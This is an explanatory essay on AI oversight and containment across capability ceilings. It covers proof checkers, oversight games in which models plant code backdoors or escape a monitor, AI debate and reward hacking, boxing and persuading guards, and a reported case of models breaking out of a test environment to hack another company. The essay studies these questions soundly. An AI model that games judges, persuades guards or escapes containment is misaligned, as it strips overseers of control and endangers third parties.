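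The Lean and Mathlib communities could still certify the proof within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted every step, and two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false step. People therefore had to judge only a short statement and some general-purpose checking software. People can verify a proof they don't understand because a machine can check it one small step at a time, while understanding it requires someone to see how the steps fit together.

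If an AI's formal proof is too long to inspect, people can trust the checker instead of the AI, as the Riemann proof shows. This answers the objection in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) that people would be forced to trust the AI. The paper also warns that the specification may be wrong, and a checker doesn't solve that problem. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) similarly argues that a formal system can verify syntax but not meaning. For example, if a bank asked for software that provably never loses a customer's money, a program that refused every transaction would pass.

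Many useful answers are easy to check without a formal proof. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of protein folding, where scientists can check a predicted shape without knowing how the AI found it. It contrasts this with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

Oversight is hardest when the work calls for open-ended judgement. If an AI recommends a negotiating position for a treaty, there may be no quick way to test the advice, and even the outcome years later may not show whether another position would have worked better. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which discusses AI in university mathematics, argues that without an easy check, overseeing a piece of work takes as much competence as doing it. People are also poor judges of how well they understand technical material, so a reviewer may not notice when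 the work has become too hard to review.

The authority to stop a system depends less directly on the capability gap. A grid operator that lets its engineers retire can lose any practical way to switch off an AI, even one that was never more capable than they were. In principle, an official could keep control of the off switch for a machine far beyond human understanding, but would need some way of knowing when to use it.

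*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes that independent auditors pick out important pieces of AI-assisted research and question the developer's staff, who would have to explain the work without help from AI. If the staff couldn't explain it between them, the auditors could hold up the research that depended on it, subject to appeal. In mathematics, this rule would hold up a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis if no one could explain it. The rule makes more sense for research on new AI systems, because no one has a complete specification of safe behaviour for a machine to check.

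### Oversight as a game between unequal players

Scalable oversight means any method by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats it as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Each model receives separate Elo ratings for its skill as a Guard and as a Houdini. The ratings use the same scale as chess, so a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini has about a 9 per cent chance of winning. The chance falls to about 1 per cent at 800 points and about 0.1 per cent at 1,200.

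However, skill at a game doesn't keep rising with general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that it stays low until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and then levels off. They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. Once a model had discovered this strategy, more general ability didn't improve its play.

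The high plateau is a ceiling set by the task. If it caps the Houdini's skill at 200 points above the Guard's, the Guard keeps about a 24 per cent chance of winning, however capable the Houdini becomes in general. That may be enough if the Houdini has to succeed repeatedly. Over ten independent attempts to break the rules, the Guard has about a 94 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with about 1 per cent at a gap of 1,200 points. But if a single success would be catastrophic, the Houdini still has a 76 per cent chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

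Designers may be able to lower the ceiling by making the task simpler. A ten-line program has few places to hide a fault, so a superintelligence might have little advantage over a good programmer. A million-line program would leave far more room for its extra skill.

### Four games and chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games that represent different kinds of oversight. They used the results to estimate how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. The success rates below are for a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability between the first overseer and the final AI.

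| Game | What the Guard does | What greater general ability improves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | Both sides, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges, but hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program | Mostly the attackers | 10.0% |
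| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Monitors, but hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 per cent success rate is barely better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A Guard that played at random would almost never win the other games, so Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it is much safer. More capable models did much better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of the faults they planted worked as intended. The working faults weren't any better hidden. In Wargames, greater ability helps the monitor more than the escaping AI, so the success rate is probably low because the game favours escape from the start.

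These percentages are rough extrapolations from models whose general ratings spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues also assumed that no player's skill levels off. If the Houdini's skill did level off, the percentages at large gaps would be higher.

A chain of overseers can do worse than a single overseer, because every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer and the system it oversees are equally skilled whenever their general ability is equal, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill. With a gap of 400 points, a single overseer succeeds 9 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so both succeed only about 6 per cent of the time.

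Now suppose the game favours the Guard by 400 points at equal ability, and the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer. A single overseer again succeeds 9 per cent of the time. But with four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and the whole chain about 33 per cent. Nested oversight therefore helps most where the overseer already has an advantage, such as access to the other model's code or reasoning.

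A ceiling on skill at the task would also limit how long the oversight chain had to be. Once the AI being overseen (Houdini) reached that ceiling, the last overseer (Guard) would face the same odds against any more capable AI. The overseer's skill can also plateau, and a more intelligent overseer would then do no better.

Without a ceiling on intelligence, each new generation of AI brings another chance for human oversight to fail. If each generation has an independent 10 per cent chance of permanently escaping control, and a new one arrives every six months, the chance that humans are still in control falls to half after about 3.3 years. Halving the pace of new generations would double this period.

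### Debate between AIs

In the kind of debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker AI picks the winner. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw they could not have found themselves once the opposing AI points it out. Debate also sets a persuasive AI against an equally persuasive opponent, which matters because a single AI can already out-argue elite human debaters.

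*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people as judges. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while talking to a single AI that argued for one answer brought no improvement. Accuracy was highest with a weighted vote among several judges, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

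These gains are real but too small for anyone to rely on a single judge for an important decision. A coin toss would have scored 50 per cent. AI judges, which would be much cheaper, had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, possibly by chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible explanation for such mixed results. The study paired stronger AIs with weaker judges on programming and logic problems. One AI proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. A single critique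 gave almost all the benefit.

Debate can also help to train AI. A model rewarded for pleasing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the model's rewards kept rising. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and then held up. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between that result and training without a critic.

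The critic could also exploit the judge. It learned to win almost every time by writing longer critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited their length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but a critic may need more to explain a subtle flaw. The gap in ability was also modest, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.

A much larger gap adds the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater may be able to build a very long argument containing an error that the honest debater cannot find. *Debate update* also points out that debate is designed for conclusions reachable by step-by-step reasoning. An experienced doctor may recognise a rare disease from thousands of earlier cases without being able to give an argument for the diagnosis. An AI with far more experience might know many things this way, and debate would give the judge little to check.

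### A race between capability and oversight

Oversight research could also benefit from better AI. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, published in October, model capability A and oversight S as competing for the same AI labour:

dA/dt = cA^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c′S^(1−β′) × (θkA)^(λ′).

Here θ is the share of AI labour that goes into oversight, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up capability research, and β measures how quickly new ideas in that field get harder to find. λ′ and β′ are the equivalents for oversight, and c, c′ and k are constants. If θ is fixed and capability is heading for a singularity, the point at which the equation makes it infinite, whether oversight keeps up depends on whether λ′ − β′ is at least as large as λ − β. A larger θ changes the dates and the size of the gap along the way, but it affects the long-run ratio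 only if the two differences are equal.

Developers could prevent the singularity by moving a growing share of labour out of capability research. Under the paper's illustrative estimates for capability research (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), moving out 47 per cent of labour by the time capability reaches ten times today's level, and 85 per cent by a thousand times, would keep growth exponential. But oversight still might not keep pace.

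Li and colleagues show this with an example in which new ideas become harder to find more quickly in oversight research than in capability research, and extra labour helps oversight less. Capability and oversight both start at 1. When capability has grown to 100, oversight receives 90 per cent of the labour but has reached only about 13. When capability has grown to 10,000, oversight receives 99 per cent of the labour but has reached only 140.

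The model has no ceiling on capability, but adding one would eventually let oversight catch up, provided that oversight doesn't have a lower ceiling of its own. Suppose capability in this example stops abruptly at 100, while oversight keeps its share of the labour. If one unit of time is how long capability takes to grow 2.7-fold before the ceiling, capability reaches 100 after 4.6 units, and oversight catches up about 55 units later. With a ceiling of 10,000, capability takes 9.2 units to reach it, and oversight needs about another 5,000. A high ceiling may therefore leave people at a disadvantage for a very long time.

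Nobody has measured λ′ or β′ for real oversight research, and equal values of S and A may not mean that oversight is adequate. Li and colleagues stress that their results don't show that safety spending is useless. Spending a larger share on oversight can still give people more time to intervene.

### More reviewers or trusted AI

If the ceiling on intelligence is low, an organisation can improve oversight by hiring enough people and giving them suitable work. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 changes to a company's software in a day, 50 of them sabotage, and each reviewer can properly check 20 changes chosen at random. If a proper check always reveals sabotage, one reviewer has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one act of sabotage, and five reviewers have a chance above 99 per cent.

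Having reviewers is not enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's AI agents leave users responsible for catching mistakes while giving them few tools to do so, and that long use of automation weakens the skills needed to catch them. The paper recommends that developers design agents that support critical judgement, and that employers adopt practices that maintain those skills. *Comprehension Audits* cites experimental evidence that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for a decision. These ordinary problems of design and management would matter even if AI never became more capable than its reviewers.

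There can also be too much material for human reviewers to read, even when the AI is no more capable than they are. After a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine. If they averaged a million tokens each (about 750,000 words), one person reading full time would need more than 30 years. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR instead spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse the transcripts, and remained unsure whether that AI was telling the truth.

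Under a high ceiling, hiring more reviewers is no longer enough. If 50 of 1,000 changes contain sabotage so subtle that a proper check reveals it only 1 per cent of the time, five reviewers have about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of it. Even with enough reviewers to check all 1,000 changes, the chance is only about 40 per cent. Oversight then has to depend on AI that people have good reason to trust, or on aims that developers gave the system before it became so capable.

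In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes a way to build a trusted overseer. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, would train a model on many experiments on another AI, so that the model could answer questions such as whether that AI has a goal it wouldn't admit to. Training would include many tasks whose answers people can verify. But success on those tasks doesn't guarantee that the model will answer honestly when people can't verify its answers, which is when they most need the overseer.

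MIRI thinks a superintelligence's aims must be right beforehand. Yudkowsky told Irving in an August 2026 debate, which gustaf (2026) published as *Transcript*, that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence. Irving, who still works on scalable oversight, strongly disagreed. Setting aims beforehand also requires oversight, because developers have to check that training produced the aims they intended. They have the best chance of doing so while the system's capabilities are still close to their own.

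Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, is between these positions. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he expects better grading of AI's work to help with the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AIs will find a solution while improving themselves. People would then have to judge that solution, and they might have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a far more capable system would keep doing what they intended.

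## Whether a more capable AI can be contained

If people can't verify the aims of a very capable AI, they can still try to limit the damage it could do by containing it, which means restricting what it can reach or affect. For example, developers might run the AI on a computer with no network connection, which Bostrom calls boxing. They might also set tripwires that shut the AI down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

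The barrier has to hold against everything the AI can do, including things the barrier's designers never thought of. Besides software, it includes the people who can unlock the server room or grant the AI a new permission, and the AI may be able to influence them. If the software almost never fails, but the AI has a one in five chance of talking an operator into connecting it to the internet, the barrier fails about one time in five.

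### Software, people and information

How well AI can be contained depends on how good it can become at finding software flaws, persuading people and planning with little information. Each ability has its own ceiling, and these ceilings may be very different.

The ceiling on finding flaws is unusual because defenders can lower it by fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws in a single Firefox release after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found them, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all (a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it). If defenders removed every flaw, even a superintelligence would have no flaws left to exploit.

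Finding nearly all of a program's flaws may not be enough. If it had 200 serious flaws, a search that found 99 per cent would leave two, and an attacker may need only one. Mozilla says it has seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is encouraging, but it covers only the flaws found so far, and a more capable AI might notice others. Developers will often want to contain their most capable AI. They would then have to test the barrier with a weaker AI or trust the contained AI to report the barrier's flaws.

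A mathematical proof would be a better defence than a search. The computer scientist Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that a small, verified proof checker will reject an invalid proof even if an AI wrote it. A barrier proved correct therefore doesn't get weaker as the AI gets more capable. But the proof covers only the properties people thought to specify, and it assumes the hardware works as described. It is also much easier to prove something about a short program that guards one connection than about a whole browser.

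A proof that a barrier is secure doesn't help if an authorised person opens it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the people guarding it to let it out. Yudkowsky is human, so this weakness would remain even if AI could never be more persuasive than a human. However, the guards were playing a game with little at stake, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private. Larger persuasion experiments since then have measured changes in opinions, donations and signatures, but not willingness to break a security rule.

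Requiring several guards to agree helps contain an AI if persuasion has a low ceiling. If the AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of persuading each of three guards, it persuades all three only once in a thousand attempts. With a 90 per cent chance for each, it persuades all three 73 per cent of the time. An argument that works on one guard will probably also work on colleagues with the same training, so the real protection is weaker than these figures suggest.

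An isolated AI would also have to work out how the barrier and its guards behave from very little evidence, and it might get only one attempt. The AI Futures Project points out that people differ by orders of magnitude in how much they learn from the same information. An AI might learn more than any of them when the evidence contains a pattern that people miss. But designers can make some facts about a barrier unpredictable at any level of intelligence. If a guard picks a 20-digit code at random and the AI sees nothing connected with it, each guess has a one in 10^20 chance of being right.

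Developers can't easily keep a modern AI ignorant of computers and people, because a language model is trained on a large share of what people have written about both before anyone tries to contain it. Training it on less would make it less able to plan how to evade containment, but also less able to do its job.

### Ordinary safeguards and the Mossad

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose controlling AI mostly with methods that engineers already use. Suppose a company lets an AI pay its suppliers. Under the principle of least privilege, the AI would have access to one bank account and nothing else. A fail-safe would hold all payments if the system malfunctioned, and a circuit breaker would stop them if the hourly total passed a set amount. Stock markets introduced circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices fell suddenly,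 possibly in part because of automated trading. The company could also audit the AI's records and delay each payment by a day so that staff could reverse mistakes.

None of these safeguards requires anyone to understand the AI or trust its aims. The limit on payments applies to an AI however capable it is, but it fails if the AI can find a flaw in the bank's software, persuade an employee to raise the limit, or plan something harmful that the limit still allows. Whether such safeguards would contain a superintelligence therefore depends on how high the ceilings are for those three abilities.

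The AI Futures Project thinks containment measures would stop a weak adversary but not a strong one. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into the Mossad (Israel's intelligence agency) and everyone else. Mickens says a good password and some care with email will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing you do will protect you from the Mossad.

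Ordinary computer security relies on three assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would break. People can trust their own software, such as spam filters, not to work against them. Few attackers will spend as much on one target as a government would. And hackers may avoid arrest for a while, but they can't overthrow the legal system that protects their victims. Intelligence agencies can't rely on all of these assumptions, so they also worry about loyalty. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to check whether its employees are Russian spies. Alignment is the AI equivalent of loyalty, and the AI Futures Project would rather build an AI with no goal of harming people than try to stop one that has that goal.

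The Mossad analogy works better for an AI that already has money, servers and human allies than for one confined to a single machine. Operators can read a confined AI's messages, halt its work and restart it from yesterday's copy, and nobody has that control over the Mossad. The analogy also doesn't make ordinary safeguards obsolete. Intelligence agencies vet their staff for loyalty but still apply the principle of least privilege, showing each person only the secrets they need for their work.

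The two sides agree that control is more workable when AI is less capable. The AI Futures Project values control while AI is close to human level, and in its AI 2027 scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. It accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never became very capable. Narayanan and Kapoor call keeping a "galaxy brain" in a box "a terrifying prospect", but say control is much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

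Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with the AI Futures Project about AI that can outdo its overseers even when they use all the AI tools they can trust. An AI would have to be more capable to do this than to outdo a single human expert. Both sides would use ordinary safeguards for less capable AI. Once AI passes this threshold, the AI Futures Project relies on alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to reach it.

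AI may reach this level at different times for different abilities. By late 2026 it could break into a hardened but undefended test network and out-argue elite debaters, but it had only matched the best forecasters. An organisation might therefore still be able to rely on well-proved software after it can no longer rely on its operators to resist persuasion. Containment can also fail before AI reaches the level at which the two views begin to differ. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal testing environment and hacked another company (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

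### A proof that applies to every computer

Alfonseca and colleagues offer a proof that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose a perfect harm-checker could determine whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful if T stops. The new program is harmful exactly when T stops, so we could use the harm-checker to find out whether T stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no procedure could always determine whether it was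 safe to let it act.

The proof doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is. An ordinary laptop can also run any program, given enough time and memory, and so can a person with a pencil, an eraser and enough paper, as Turing remarked. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca thinks it would be impossible to fully control even an AI that was only as intelligent as people, and asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. If the theorem ruled out safe AI, it would do so whether the ceiling on intelligence is low or high.

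*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that the theorem rules out only a method that works for every program, whereas engineers need to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. CSER adds that developers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

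Alfonseca and colleagues don't claim the result makes safety hopeless in practice. They say people would at best have to accept an "arbitrarily small" error rate, but not zero. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), notes that nobody can prove opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. It adds that we may not be able to assume the same practical safety for a superintelligence.

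A newer theorem shows more precisely what a gatekeeper can and can't do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines an AI that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must never let one perform a forbidden action. The gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the programs and watching them, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform a forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, which no one has proved or disproved, is true.

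But the gatekeeper can refuse to run it. The gatekeeper needs only a list that includes every program it must allow and no forbidden ones, and it can turn away anything else. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the impossible cases were "adversarial rather than typical". Intelligence may still matter, because a capable and hostile AI could write difficult programs on purpose. The gatekeeper would then have to refuse more programs and would get less useful work from the AI.

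Developers can also build safety in from the start. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a system keeps a proven property if its parts are proven to have that property and are combined in ways proven to preserve it. They also suggest a filter that checks each output against a rule and replaces any forbidden output with a harmless one. As long as the AI and the filter always finish running, no forbidden output gets through. Writing a rule that specifies which outputs are harmful is harder. A rule against sending passwords is easy to write, but a rule against bad advice about a treaty would require someone to recognise bad advice.

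### The pressure to connect

A completely isolated AI is safe, but nobody has a reason to run it, because nothing it discovers can get out. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of an AI in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) see no strong reason to think that human intelligence is an upper limit, so in *Thinking inside the box* they consider how people might safely use a far more capable AI. They examine a compromise called an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. One problem is that people act on its answers. If a hospital followed all of an oracle's advice, the oracle would in effect choose every patient's treatment, even if it weren't connected to any other system.

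Restricting the AI's answers reduces its influence. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to limit it to answering yes or no, which conveys at most one bit of information per answer. Twenty such answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. That might be enough to choose among known drugs, but far too little to describe a complicated new one.

An oracle can be both safe and useful when a machine can check its work. For example, a boxed AI could send a mathematical proof straight to a checker like Lean, and people would see only whether the proof was valid. But no such checker exists for most questions governments and companies ask.

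This pressure to loosen the restrictions exists under any ceiling. Even an AI no better than an office clerk is more useful if nobody has to copy its work from one computer to another. If the ceiling is high, each new connection could bring more benefit but also more danger. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks "end-to-end". They expect the risks to limit this, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good for business.

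That check works best for frequent mistakes that hurt the company making them. Suppose connecting an AI to everything saves a company money every day, but carries a one in a thousand chance each year of a disaster that mostly harms other people. The typical company would never see a disaster, but if 2,000 companies did this, there would be about two disasters a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to fill such gaps. They point to steamboats, meatpacking and mining, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the costs. But they acknowledge that a careless company going out of business would be little consolation if it had already destroyed civilisation. This is one reason they want to limit how much any company's AI controls.

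## Whether promises of benefit and warnings of danger assume the same ceiling

The benefits that tempt companies to give an AI more access, and the dangers of doing so, both depend on how capable AI can become. Each side accuses the other of changing the assumed ceiling to suit its conclusion. An optimist who expects AI to cure most diseases but calls an AI takeover science fiction seems to assume a high ceiling for medicine and a low one for conflict. A pessimist who expects AI to defeat humanity but doubts that it can cure cancer seems to do the opposite. Either could be right, because AI may have more room to improve at one task than at another, or one task may need less ability. But each needs a reason for the difference, and has to apply that reason even when it supports an unwelcome conclusion.

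### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written one long essay about what AI could do if everything went well, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), and another about what could go wrong, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The second essay repeats the first one's definition of "powerful AI": a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Both essays therefore assume the same level of capability, so any inconsistency between them must lie in what Amodei expects that capability to achieve.

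Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labour or capital its marginal return. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking the same question about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with this task, and how soon? He lists five things that can hold an intelligent system back:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace
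- missing data, as in particle physics
- complexity, as in chaotic systems
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the need for consent
- the laws of physics.

He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

Amodei thinks about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. One was CRISPR gene editing. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that cleverer researchers would have realised this sooner, and guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. But the CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, because we know that this overlooked idea worked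 and we forget the many equally plausible ideas that somebody had to test and discard.

His forecast for cancer goes further than his method supports. He says death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and that cuts of 95 per cent or more seem possible. At that rate, a century of progress would cut them by 87 per cent, and a 95 per cent cut would take about 148 years.

### The same limits in the second essay

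The second essay mostly drops the constraints from humans, for a reason Amodei gave in the first. An AI with good aims would not break laws or hurt people to get results, but an AI with bad aims might, and so might a dictator who controlled one.

He is less consistent about treating the speed of the outside world as a limit. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, he says that many effects of powerful AI, good and bad, may arrive a few years after the AI does. But he also imagines swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, and says only that AI could speed up their manufacture. The first essay estimates how long a drug would take to get through its trials, but the 2026 essay doesn't estimate how long the drone factories would take to build.

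By 2026, Amodei had almost stopped treating complexity as a limit on AI. In 2024 he compared the economy to a chaotic system and doubted that AI could plan one centrally. In 2026 he writes that a country without powerful AI would be "outsmarted at every turn" by one that had it, as in a war between humans and mice. But wars are hard to predict too, and if irreducible error is high, even a general who predicts better than the enemy gains only a modest advantage. Amodei does hedge some of these claims. For example, after suggesting ways that AI might defeat nuclear deterrence, he adds that they may not be feasible.

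The essays differ most on persuasion. In the first, Amodei worries that some people will refuse the benefits of AI, as some refuse vaccines, and calls this a difficult problem. In the second, he expects an AI that knew people for months or years to be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people". Part of the difference is ethical, since he rules out coercing people for their own good. He also imagines, in the first essay, giving everyone a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević, so he already assumed that AI could be very good at political persuasion. But if AI could change most people's ideology, it should be able to honestly persuade many of them to get vaccinated, unless its power to persuade depends mostly on lies and control over information. Neither essay offers evidence on how much it depends on them.

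Self-improvement raises a similar problem. The first essay predicts in a footnote that AI will help build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because other factors will increasingly limit what extra intelligence can do. The second warns that the same process could give the leader a runaway advantage. If the footnote is right, each increase in the leader's intelligence advantage should add less power than the last, except where a small edge decides the winner.

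In his 2024 essay, Amodei described economic growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario" that would not happen by default. In his 2026 essay, he recalls having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent may be possible, but omits that caveat and uses the range when warning that a few people could become dangerously rich.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the second essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements and work. That is a fair description of Amodei's general position and his definition of AI, but not of what he says about complexity or persuasion.

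### An optimist and a pessimist

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) dismisses the idea of software that will "decide to murder the human race" as something from the movies. Yet he expects AI to do far better than people at anything they now use their intelligence for, and to help with goals as ambitious as "curing all diseases", as Fudzilla quotes him. This looks like a clear case of assuming a higher ceiling for AI's benefits than for its dangers.

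Andreessen's argument against a takeover is that AI has no motive. He says it "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it isn't alive (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues similarly. According to CoinGeek, he expects AI to surpass people in most domains and help cure diseases, but says that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate. Both men can therefore accept a very high ceiling on AI's intelligence without contradicting themselves.

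The argument that AI has no motives of its own doesn't rule out harm when a person supplies the motive. Andreessen also says the greatest risk is that China achieves global dominance in AI and spreads authoritarian control, so he expects AI to give a hostile government great power. Even though it isn't alive, an AI can also do harm while carrying out a task, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked another company.

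The physician Emilia Javorsky takes nearly the opposite position. She works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she argues that lack of intelligence isn't what holds back cancer research. AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins because scientists had spent decades building a database of known shapes, and no comparable database exists for cancer. More than 90 per cent of the drugs that work against cancer in mice fail in people. Most trials have to follow patients for five or six years, and AI can't create more patients. Companies also abandon promising drugs that wouldn't make enough money, such as antibiotics that doctors would keep in reserve.

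Javorsky thinks superintelligence would fail to cure cancer, but she counts extinction among the risks of building it. She is "super bullish" on specialised AI tools for medicine, and objects to companies spending over $540 billion on the race to superintelligence in 2026 when the US National Cancer Institute spends $7.2 billion a year. Her two beliefs about superintelligence are compatible if the route to extinction avoids the steps that slow medicine down. For example, an AI that attacked computer networks wouldn't have to wait for a clinical trial. She doesn't describe such a route in the interview, so listeners can't check whether the obstacles she sees in medicine would also make it harder for an AI to cause extinction.

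Javorsky's case against the promise of AI cures is weakest where she treats the shortage of data as something AI must accept. Amodei's "virtual biologist" would design experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out, so it could collect some of the missing data itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees with much of her essay on the subject, but says in *F Cancer* that it underrates better algorithms. He says beating cancer will take AI that reasons better about biology and changes to how companies develop and test drugs.

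The interviewer, Tristan Harris, is easier to accuse of inconsistency. He calls superintelligence a "genie" that won't produce the cancer treatments. He then asks whether it is a good idea to make systems that already deceive people and hack computers "a million times more powerful", but an AI that much more powerful would probably also be good at collecting medical data.

### One ceiling for four tasks

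To tell whether claims assume different ceilings or their tasks really differ, a reader can identify each claim's task, the ability that task needs, and whatever it needs besides intelligence, then apply one ceiling to every task. The table does this for a low ceiling, where AI only matches the best human experts but runs in many cheap copies, and for a high one.

| Task | Ability needed | What else it needs | Low ceiling | High ceiling |
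|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new cancer drug | Understanding tumours and designing molecules | Patient data, trials, approval, manufacturing | More candidate drugs, waiting for trials | Better drugs and smaller trials, but still years of waiting |
| A large cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Computing power and a way in | Cheap attacks on many targets | Attacks that only comparable AI could stop |
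| An engineered pathogen | Expert biological knowledge and practical skill | Materials, laboratory work, time and a willing person | More people able to attempt it | Possibly worse pathogens, with some laboratory delays remaining |
| Winning an election by persuasion | Changing how people vote | Voters' attention, and weaker rival campaigns | Could decide a close election | Could decide a one-sided one, if persuasion has enough headroom |

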